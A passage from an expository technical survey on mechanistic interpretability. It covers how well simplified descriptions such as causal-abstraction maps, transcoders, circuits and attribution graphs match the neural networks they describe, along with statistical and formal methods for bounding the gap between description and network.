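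Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The algorithm had one variable, for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Flexible maps matched untrained models of all four sizes to the algorithm perfectly. After training, only the two larger models could do the task. The two smaller ones could still be matched to the algorithm, but less accurately than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late training leaves the hidden states of small models in a form from which a map can't easily extract the information.

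The most direct evidence comes from networks whose algorithm was known in advance. Sutter and colleagues gave a network three pairs of objects, with P, Q and R recording whether the first, second and third pairs matched. The correct answer was (P and Q) or (Q and R), which is equivalent to Q and (P or R). They used interchange intervention training to make the network store "P and Q" and "Q and R" in its second layer, then tested both formulas as descriptions of that layer.

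| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | Accuracy for that algorithm | Accuracy for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Neurons or rotation | Nearly perfect | About 75% |
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | Flexible | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Q and (P or R) | Neurons or rotation | Nearly perfect | About 65% |
| Q and (P or R) | Flexible | Perfect | Perfect |

The simple maps gave the right verdict in both cases, and the flexible ones could not tell the algorithms apart.

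### Restricting the map and testing on new inputs

One response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. The theorem then no longer applies, and the experiment with known algorithms suggests that simple maps can pick out the right algorithm. But this assumes that a network stores each piece of information in its own set of directions in a layer, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against it, including recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear way. If a network stores a variable in some other form, a search restricted to rotations will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it.

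Sutter and colleagues do not think anyone has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be. They lean towards rotations because, in the largest Pythia model, the accuracy with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map was close to perfect from the start. But they say they cannot justify this preference formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.

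The other reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. The proof of the theorem builds a map that memorises every case, and such a map should fail on new ones. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with different names, they found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still matched the algorithm perfectly with a flexible map, and reasonably well with a rotation.

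A test on new inputs catches memorising but may not catch a map that solves the task by itself. The untrained equality network reached over 80% accuracy on new swaps because the map had learned something general about the task. Searching for a map on an untrained copy of the same network gives a useful baseline, because any accuracy the untrained copy reaches has to come from the map.

A low score is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model, they found no good map for one version, even though it did the task well. They attribute this to their search, which they had not tuned carefully, rather than to the model.

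### More than one correct description

Even without extreme maps, several descriptions can fit the same network. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can match one network and that one algorithm can match several different parts of a network.

Some of this variety is harmless. For hierarchical equality, one algorithm stores both L and R, and another stores only L and handles the other pair in the final step. Anything that matches the first algorithm also matches the second, because the second is a coarser account of the first. Neither of the two formulas for P, Q and R is a coarser account of the other. One has a variable for "P and Q", the other has a variable for "P or R", and a network could store either variable without storing the other. Claims about the answers are the same under both formulas, but a claim about which variable the network stores is true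 under only one of them.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that a network must match an algorithm to implement it, but that a match does not guarantee that it does. They ask whether two networks have the same interpretation, without asking which interpretation is correct. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

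Checking every possible network is infeasible, so a score called congruity estimates whether two networks work the same way. The method makes variants of each network by altering components that seem to have no effect on the task, on the assumption that such changes leave the interpretation unchanged. It then compares each network's hidden values with those of one of its own variants and with those of the other network. If the two networks work the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time. If they work differently, it should almost always be closer. Congruity runs from 0 for networks that are always distinguishable to 1 for networks that never are.

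To check the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two look for duplicates. They turned each program into 100 networks of varying design. Networks from the same program had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between a sorting program and a duplicate-finding one.

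On the sentence-completion task that Sutter and colleagues used, earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use the same circuit, and that GPT-2 models use a different one. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If a model with 2.8 billion parameters works the same way as one with 160 million, researchers might need to study only the smaller one. But two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

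The method shares some weaknesses with the descriptions it is meant to compare. It depends on correctly identifying the components that don't matter. In the network with the rare token, the part that reacts to t could be wrongly counted among them because it has no effect on ordinary sentences. The method also compares hidden values only up to a linear transformation, so, like a search restricted to rotations, it assumes something about how networks store information. A high score means that a finding about one network probably applies to the other, but it does not show what the shared algorithm is.

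### What each kind of claim requires

As with merged networks, proving that a network never does something requires an over-approximation that covers every input in a stated range. To show that it sometimes does, we only need to run it on one input where it does.

"The network does not use t" means that any two inputs differing only in t get the same answer. Because this is a claim about pairs of runs, it is a hyperproperty, and a description that allows either answer cannot support it, even if the description is a correct over-approximation of single runs. A proof has to analyze two copies of the network together or show that the omitted parts do not affect the answer on any input.

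Claims about how a network computes its answer depend most on the map between the network's internal states and the variables of the simplified description. The kind of map has to be chosen before the search for a particular one. For each intermediate variable, replacing its value with the value from another input has to have the same effect in the network as in the description, on inputs unlike those used in the search. Rival algorithms, and the same algorithm tested on an untrained network, should do clearly worse under the same kind of map. Even then the evidence is experimental, unless someone has checked every input and every swap, as we can for the AND network.

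A random sample of the relevant inputs is enough to support a claim that the network usually behaves in some way. If the description and the network agree on all of 10,000 random sentences, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.03% of such sentences. There could still be a token that reverses the answer in one sentence in a million, and the estimate no longer applies if the mix of sentences changes.

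The last column of the table applies each condition to the description "a AND b" of the language model that reverses its answer when it reads t.

| Claim | Example | What the description must satisfy | Does "a AND b" support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | The network never answers "yes" when a is false | It allows every answer the network can give, on every input in the stated range | No, because of sentences with t |
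| Sometimes | Some sentence gets the answer "yes" | It supplies an input, and the network gives that answer when we run it | Yes, after one run |
| Does not use | The answer does not depend on t | Changing t alone never changes the answer, proved for pairs of inputs | No, and the claim is false |
| Computes by | The network stores a and b separately and then combines them | Swaps agree on new inputs, under a kind of map fixed in advance, and rival algorithms fail | Only for sentences without t, and only if the swaps agree |
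| Usually | The answer is a AND b for at least 99.9% of ordinary sentences | It agrees with the network on a large random sample of those sentences | Yes, while t stays rare |

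## Do simplified descriptions still match the network on new inputs?

The rare token t was an invented example of an input that a description gets wrong because nobody tested it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in trained networks in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified one part of a small transformer at a time and compared the simplified version with the original on familiar inputs and new kinds of input.

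### Matching brackets

The main task was to predict closing brackets. After "([]{}", for example, the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The training sentences used 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer.

An attention head determines how much the network draws on each earlier position. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another list called a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives that position. In these networks, the first layer seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was. The second layer then looked for the most recent opening bracket at the current depth, which is the one to close next.

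Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first finds the directions in which the keys and queries from 1,000 training sentences vary most, and discards the other directions. The second clusters the keys and queries and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. The third, one-hot attention, leaves the keys and queries unchanged but puts all the weight on the best-matching position. Unlike the other two, it doesn't depend on data.

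Each version was tested on three sets of sentences. In the first, the sequence of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training, but with different bracket types. The second had new sequences, and the third had deeper nesting than in training. The original networks were perfect or nearly perfect on the first two sets and about 75% accurate on the third.

| Simplification | Familiar structures | New structures | Greater depths |
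|---|---|---|---|
| Main directions only | Nearly 100% the same predictions with 4 of 32 dimensions | Clearly lower agreement | Clearly lower agreement |
| Cluster centres | Close agreement | Lower agreement | Lower agreement |
| One-hot attention | Close agreement | Close agreement | Differs, and is slightly more accurate than the network |

A researcher who checked the four-dimensional version only on familiar structures would have concluded that it captured the whole mechanism. It kept the coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. Because a bracket and its partner are always an odd number of steps apart, this information narrows the search for the partner but doesn't identify it. On new structures, the simplified versions tended to attend to a position an even number of places away from the correct one.

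Even with eight dimensions, the simplified network did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network uses extra directions for greater depths, and that the method dropped them because none of the 1,000 sentences were that deep. Including deeper sentences might help, but the method could still drop directions that matter for rare inputs if they account for little of the variation.

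### Computer code

The second experiment used networks with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the keys and queries of one head at a time. For the characters that the original network predicted correctly, they counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

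The gap was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which a network can often guess from nearby text. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one head from 64 dimensions to 16 reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

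New inputs do not always cause a gap. Agreement was no lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in human-written code indicate which bracket comes next. In a third task, translating commands such as "turn thrice" into actions, Friedman and colleagues found no gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations, and a small one when sequences were longer than in training. Agreement on familiar inputs was high throughout the bracket experiments, so it could not have predicted these differences.

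### Errors in both directions

The low-dimensional versions understate the network's ability to match brackets. From them, one might conclude that the network cannot match brackets at depth 12, when it often can. One-hot attention overstates this ability at greater depths, where the original network sometimes gives most weight to the right bracket but spreads the rest over others, and then answers wrongly. The one-hot version ignores the other brackets and answers correctly.

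A merged network errs only upwards, but the direction of these descriptions' errors depends on the simplification and the input. A description that performs worse than the network could mislead someone arguing that the network lacks a skill, and one that performs better could mislead someone arguing that the network is reliable.

These networks are tiny by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues changed only one component at a time. They warned that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger differences. Later researchers have replaced much of the computation in much bigger models, though mostly with a different kind of simplification. The evidence on new inputs is less systematic for that work.

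### Replacement networks

In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions, and blocks of neurons called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) process each position separately. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, built from learned units called features. It is trained to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input with few features active at once. Ideally, each feature then stands for something recognisable, such as "Texas".

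In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the version that Anthropic uses. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the network's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active on an average token. Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement network that keeps the original attention heads.

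To study one prompt, researchers build a local replacement network. It fixes the attention weights and the numbers used to rescale internal values at what they were when the original model read the prompt. It also adds an error term at every layer and token position, equal to the MLP's real output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. The local replacement network then matches the original model exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that this match holds only for the given prompt, because the error terms are computed from it.

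Suppose an MLP computes the absolute value of x, but its transcoder has learned only ReLU(x), which gives the same output when x is positive. The prompt gives x = −1, so the error term is 1.

| x | Original | Transcoder alone | Transcoder plus the error term from x = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The corrected version is exact at −1 but wrong at the other two inputs, including 3, where the uncorrected version was right. Exact agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are the right ones. A transcoder with no features would agree just as well, because its error terms would supply the entire output.

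It matters how much the error terms influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph, which traces the influence of tokens, features and error terms on the model's output. Nothing in the graph feeds into an error term, so any path that leads back to one stops there without an explanation. In one of their example graphs, 61% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt's tokens and the other 39% to error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traces back to the tokens.

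*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier study that built circuits from features of a related kind. The circuits the researchers interpreted scored only 0.21 for faithfulness. Removing certain error terms severely disrupted the model, so the interpreted part of the circuit depended on a part that nobody had interpreted.

### How often the outputs agree

Without error terms or frozen attention, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the rate is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes easier cases.

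Other replacement networks score much higher on narrower tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studies how language models store and use information from earlier in a task. On prompts from that task, its replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The two figures come from different models and prompts, so they don't show that one method is better. The higher figure was measured on the task under study and may not hold for other text.

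An agreement rate also needs a baseline. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) compares a language model with a version trained further on reasoning. The two agree on about 61% of next tokens, since many tokens are easy to predict. A replacement that agreed with its original at that rate on unfiltered text might be no closer to the original than a differently trained model is.

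The differences are easier to see in image generation. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLPs of an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell], without error terms. The new images kept the composition, object placement and general style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. Such a replacement could support a claim about where the model places objects, but would be a poor basis for one about how it draws fine detail.

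### The same outputs by a different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues say there is "no guarantee" that a replacement works in the same way as the network, even if the two agree perfectly. Their transcoder could reproduce the training data exactly and still have learned a different function, which would give different results on unusual inputs.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example in which a transcoder computes an answer differently from the network it was trained to imitate. The network returns the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number. A transcoder trained on varied lists learns the same method. But when one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised that list and produced the whole answer at once. The original network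 handles that list like any other. The transcoder learned the shortcut because its training rewards using few features, and the shortcut uses one feature instead of three.

The outputs still match, but the two networks respond differently to a small change. If we raise the first number of the special list slightly, only the first output of the original changes, whereas the memorising feature changes the first three. Olah therefore added a penalty for such differences, which removed the memorising feature, although some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and expects that perfectly matching a large model's responses would be undesirable, because some of them are side effects of how it packs many features into few neurons.

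*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares such responses in Gemma 3 language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using six transcoders. In late layers, the transcoders matched the original MLPs' responses less well than a sparse set of the original neurons did, by 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment. Almost all of the transcoders' match came from features that closely resembled single neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders much better than neurons, but they measured how interpretable the units were and how much of a graph they explained.

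Cross-layer transcoders have a further weakness, because a feature that writes directly to a late layer can skip the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper that its authors also published as a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this with a hand-built network. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

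e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer combines them as i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs, but used no second-layer features. Its eight active features formed a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the answer.

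We can tell the two apart by intervening on e. Let a = c = 1 and b = d = −1, so that e and g are both 1 and the answer is 1. If we hold e at 0, the original network's second layer gives ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. The lookup table uses only the inputs, so its answer is still 1. The claim that the answer depends on e is therefore true of the network but false of the lookup table.

The paper traces the shortcut to the training objective, which penalizes each active feature but adds very little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. It also reports signs of the same bias in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer had roughly equal numbers throughout. In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, a cross-layer transcoder's graphs attributed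 almost all feature influence to the first two layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

One reader of the post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it causes wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an example of the two networks disagreeing on an input outside the 16. An author replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still compute the answer differently, as two methods of multiplication do. That difference matters for a claim about whether a model works through intermediate steps or looks up a memorised answer.

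### Features in random networks

Interpretability methods can also find apparent structure in networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of many sizes and on copies with random parameters. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal values as a combination of a few learned features. In many settings, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores for how well they reconstructed those values and how easily an automated system could explain the features.

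A high score therefore doesn't show that the features play a part in a computation the network learned. Heap and colleagues call the scores "useful but insufficient" and recommend routinely testing a random copy of the network, the same check that exposed overly flexible causal-abstraction maps. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises a similar concern about circuits found by switching off parts of a network. Earlier work had found that switching off parts of a random network can leave one that does well on vision tasks, so the search itself may produce the circuit.

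The features a sparse autoencoder learns can also depend on the random values its training starts from. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite evidence of this in *Position* and see it as a limit on using the features as a stand-in for the model.

Transcoders may be less prone to these problems than sparse autoencoders because they have to reproduce an MLP's computation, not only the values it produces. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares the two methods on a model whose true features are known. The average similarity between the learned features and the true ones was 0.71 for transcoders and 0.47 for sparse autoencoders, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even transcoders recovered the true features only approximately, and this was in a setting designed for testing.

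### Error terms and interventions

Defenders of replacement networks can accept most of these findings. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes its graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. The error terms show where the features don't fully match the original model, and researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on that model. The public software for the method, *circuit-tracer*, includes both error terms and interventions.

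Error terms can warn researchers that a simplified description has failed. Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a request to write malware, in which the spelling and capital letters were scrambled. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks failed on similarly unusual inputs. With a low-dimensional projection and no error term, researchers would have to run the original network for comparison to detect such a failure.

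But the error terms cover only the MLPs. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". The graph does not explain why the model attended to that word, because the method takes the attention weights as given. No error term marks this omission. This kind of copying, done by induction heads, produced the largest gap in the Java experiment.

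Interventions offer stronger support because they test the original model. For instance, a graph may suggest that a model uses a feature for Texas to produce "Austin". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that when researchers replace that feature with one for California, the model answers "Sacramento". The paper criticises the usual test of transcoders, which checks only whether the outputs match, but accepts that this intervention measures an effect on the original model. The intervention would be informative even if the replacement network were wrong elsewhere.

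Interventions can also show where a hypothesis is too simple. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, where one computes the last digit and others estimate the approximate size. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

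Across 20 prompts on the 18-layer model, researchers suppressed every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The graph's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, which is good evidence that the graphs capture something real. The experiment did not test the whole mechanism, because the researchers held the attention weights fixed during the interventions too. They also note that their method nearly forces a feature's direct effect on the next one to agree with the graph, so only the indirect effects on later features really test it. In their case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

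They then made the same changes in the local replacement network and in the original model and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8. They differed more with each following layer, and their sizes diverged even more than their directions. The graphs therefore predicted the effects of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

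## How can the gap between a description and the network be bounded?

A description that sometimes disagrees with its network can still support a claim if we know how often they disagree. Suppose they give different answers on at most a share e of some distribution of inputs. Whenever the network gives a forbidden answer, either the description gives it too or the two disagree, so

network's failure rate ≤ description's failure rate + e.

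If the description and the network disagree on at most a share e of a given set of inputs, the network's failure rate on those inputs is within e of the description's rate. For example, if the description provably never fails, the network fails on at most a share e of them. This bound requires a value for e, which is difficult to find.

### What a random sample can establish

If a description and the network disagree on a fraction e of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random inputs is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. After 3,000 samples without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that e is below about 0.1%, which still allows about 1,000 disagreements in a million queries.

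| Random inputs | Disagreements found | Upper limit on e, 95% confidence | Failures this allows in a million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 2,600 |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a token like t, which reverses a model's answers, occurs in one input in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

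The limit applies only to the distribution we sampled. If another distribution makes no input more than ten times as likely, the disagreeing inputs together also become at most ten times as likely, so e can grow at most tenfold. But a user who puts t in every query makes some inputs 100,000 times as likely, and e could then grow so much that the limit is useless.

The sample must also be fresh. If a researcher tests 100 descriptions on the same 3,000 inputs and keeps one that never disagreed, each of the 100 had a chance of passing by luck. To keep the overall risk at 5%, we can allow each description a risk of only 0.05%, which raises the limit on e from 0.1% to about 0.25%.

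### Comparing every step

Matching a network's answers is weak evidence that a description captures how the network reaches them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) adapts abstract interpretation to test the intermediate steps as well. The method divides the network and the description into the same number of consecutive parts. After each part, a map α turns the network's hidden values into the description's symbols, and a map γ turns symbols back into hidden values. Four conditions, which the paper calls axioms, must hold on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs.

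| Axiom | One side of the comparison | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Run the network's first i parts, then apply α | Run the description's first i parts |
| Component equivalence | Run the network's first i parts, then apply α | Run the network's first i − 1 parts, apply α, then run the description's part i |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's answer | Run the description's first i parts, apply γ, then let the network finish |
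| Component replaceability | The network's answer | Run the network, but let the description do part i, with α before it and γ after it |

Component equivalence is close to the completeness equation of abstract interpretation, but it may fail on a few inputs, and its maps need not form a Galois connection. The map γ returns one typical hidden state for a symbol rather than every state the symbol covers, so the description isn't an over-approximation. It can omit behaviors the network has as well as include ones it lacks.

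Palumbo and colleagues count the violations on a test set and report an upper limit on ε at 95% confidence. They calculate this limit with the Clopper-Pearson method, an exact form of the sampling arithmetic above.

Their main example is a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂", and up to five variables, and the network must say whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. It has two layers and was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to the description, it works in three parts:

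1. A parser turns the text into a list of clauses.
2. A set of 34 neurons tests the clauses against the 32 possible assignments. A small decision tree for each neuron predicts whether it fires.
3. An "or" step answers "satisfiable" if any of the 34 neurons fires.

| Part | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
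| Neurons | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| "Or" step | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

The parser's 0.004% corresponds to no mismatches in 80,000 formulas when "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₁" count as the same clause. If order counts, the figure rises to 84.9%, but order does not affect the logic and has little effect on the network's second layer. The 18.2% for the neurons is less bad than it looks, because a formula counts as a mismatch if even one of its 34 predictions is wrong.

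Palumbo and colleagues also tried simpler rules, under which a neuron fires whenever any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. These rules predicted the neurons less accurately than the decision trees did, with a mismatch of 30.9%. Yet when the rules replaced the network's first two parts, the answer changed on at most 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the trees. Comparing only the answers would therefore have favored the less accurate account of the neurons.

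The replacement also depended on the value γ gives firing neurons. A neuron counts as firing above 0.5, but γ sets each firing neuron to 2, which real neurons often don't reach. When γ used a lower value, replacing the neurons changed up to 24.9% of the answers. So the replaceability figures show that the network gives the right answer from states in which γ has separated firing from non-firing neurons more clearly than the network itself does.

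### A check that depends on what counts as equal

The other test case is a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier concluded that it represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them with trigonometric identities, and picks the answer with the highest total. These intermediate values are continuous, so they almost never match exactly, and the researchers have to decide which values count as equal.

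For the middle step, Palumbo and colleagues treated two states as equal if they led to the same results in all later steps of both the network and the description. The description then matched perfectly, with an upper limit of 0.03% on the error. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, ε was 1, so the check failed completely. They conclude that the description doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour. Treating states with the same effects as equal removes irrelevant variation, but also most of what a check of the internal values could have found.

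This network has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so a researcher could test them all instead of sampling and get exact error rates, with no confidence level needed.

The axioms also don't specify which maps are allowed. Suppose a network stores 1/x where the description has x. If α must be linear, prefix equivalence fails, because no straight line passes through more than two points of the curve. If α may be any function, it can compute 1/x itself and the description passes. Palumbo and colleagues say that an analyst would prefer to keep such computation in the description, but the axioms don't require this. Unrestricted maps cause the same problem for causal abstraction.

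### Why good parts don't guarantee a good whole

Suppose each part of a description satisfies component equivalence with an error of at most ε₀. The description's result after i parts can be wrong only if part i went wrong or the result after i − 1 parts was already wrong. Each part therefore adds at most ε₀ to the error, so the error after i parts is at most i × ε₀.

If a description has twenty parts, each wrong on 5% of inputs, at least one part can be wrong on as many as 100% of inputs, so checking the parts separately guarantees nothing about the whole. The figure reaches 100% when no two parts fail on the same input. If the errors were independent, all twenty parts would be right on only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of inputs.

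Palumbo and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for replaceability only under strong assumptions. Every part of the network has to be reversible, and γ has to undo α exactly. Ordinary layers with ReLU aren't reversible, because ReLU sends every negative number to zero.

One experiment damaged the description of the formula-solving network by replacing each clause from the parser with a random clause 1% of the time. Component equivalence for the neurons and the "or" step did not change, because that check always starts from the real network's values. Prefix equivalence at the last step, which measures agreement on the final answer, worsened from 1.3% to 3.2%.

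Adding up component errors can also greatly overestimate the total error. For the undamaged description, the three errors add up to about 18.6%, while the measured disagreement on answers is at most 1.3%. Most mistakes about individual neurons don't change the result of the "or" step, because one wrong neuron rarely matters when several others fire. If we can run the whole chain, it is better to measure its error directly.

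Even the full set of checks can miss an error when a network computes something twice. If the description is wrong about both copies, replacing one leaves the other to supply the right value, so the answer doesn't change. Palumbo and colleagues propose a further axiom that covers replacing any set of parts at once, but say nobody can evaluate it efficiently in its current form.

### Proving that a circuit agrees over a whole region

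A neural network verifier can prove a bound on the gap, instead of measuring the gap on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed both the same input. In the copy, they hold every neuron outside the circuit at a fixed value, usually zero. The verifier then has to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a continuous region. This is a form of self-composition that pairs two different systems instead of two copies of the same one.

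The network from the discussion of merging has h₁ = ReLU(2a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + 3b) and output h₁ + h₂. Suppose the circuit is h₂ alone, the tolerance is 0.2, and the region is all a and b from 0 to 0.1. At a = b = 0 the circuit and the network agree exactly, so a test at that point passes. At a = b = 0.1 they differ by 0.3, so the circuit can't be proved to stay within the tolerance across the region, and h₁ has to stay in the circuit.

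Running both systems on the same input also tightens the bound. The network's output lies between 0 and 0.7 and the circuit's between 0 and 0.4, so from these ranges alone they could differ by as much as 0.7. A verifier that tracks a and b through both systems can cancel h₂, which appears in both outputs, and find that the maximum difference is 0.3.

Hadad and colleagues use this proof to find circuits. They start with the whole network, remove one component at a time, and keep each removal only if the verifier can still prove agreement. For comparison, they run the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead of the proof. Each circuit covers small neighbourhoods of three test images. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) or German traffic signs (GTSRB), or guide an aircraft along a runway (TaxiNet).

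| Task | Components in the network | Largest change to each input value | Average size, sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that agree throughout the region | Average size, proved circuits | Average time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
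| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(The MNIST network's layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which makes 34, although the paper counts 31.)

All the proved circuits agree with the network throughout their regions because the search accepts a removal only with a proof. The more informative result is that the guarantee required only a few extra components. The sampled search took less than half a second per circuit, and the proved search took thousands of times more computation. The percentages leave out the 1% to 5% of circuits for which the verifier ran out of time.

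The proof's guarantee depends on how agreement is measured. For the classifiers, Hadad and colleagues allowed the correct class's score to differ between the circuit and the network by at most 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. The other classes' scores could differ by more, so the circuit may still choose a different class. In another experiment on digits, they required the correct class to stay ahead of the runner-up by at least half its original margin. Under this requirement, 73% of the sampled circuits passed, with an average of 5 neurons, while the proved circuits needed 12.

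Larger regions need larger circuits, and at some point a circuit that provably agrees with the network includes almost all of it. When each input value of the digit network could change by up to 0.05, the proved circuits kept about 29 of the 34 neurons, and none of the sampled circuits agreed with the network throughout the region.

### What the left-out neurons may do

Holding the neurons outside the circuit at zero is arbitrary, because the network may never produce a zero there. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a stronger kind of agreement, which must hold for every combination of values those neurons take on inputs in a region. To prove it, they run the full network on an input z that varies over the region, copy the left-out neurons' values into the circuit, and run the circuit on a fixed input x. The circuit's output must stay within the tolerance for every z in the region.

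Of the circuits found by setting the other neurons to zero, between 38% and 58% passed, depending on the task. When they were set to their average values instead, 33% to 63% passed. The search with proofs again found circuits of similar size, and all of them passed. For photographs, these circuits took an average of 90 minutes each to find and kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they are proved descriptions of the network but simplify it very little.

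### Four meanings of "minimal"

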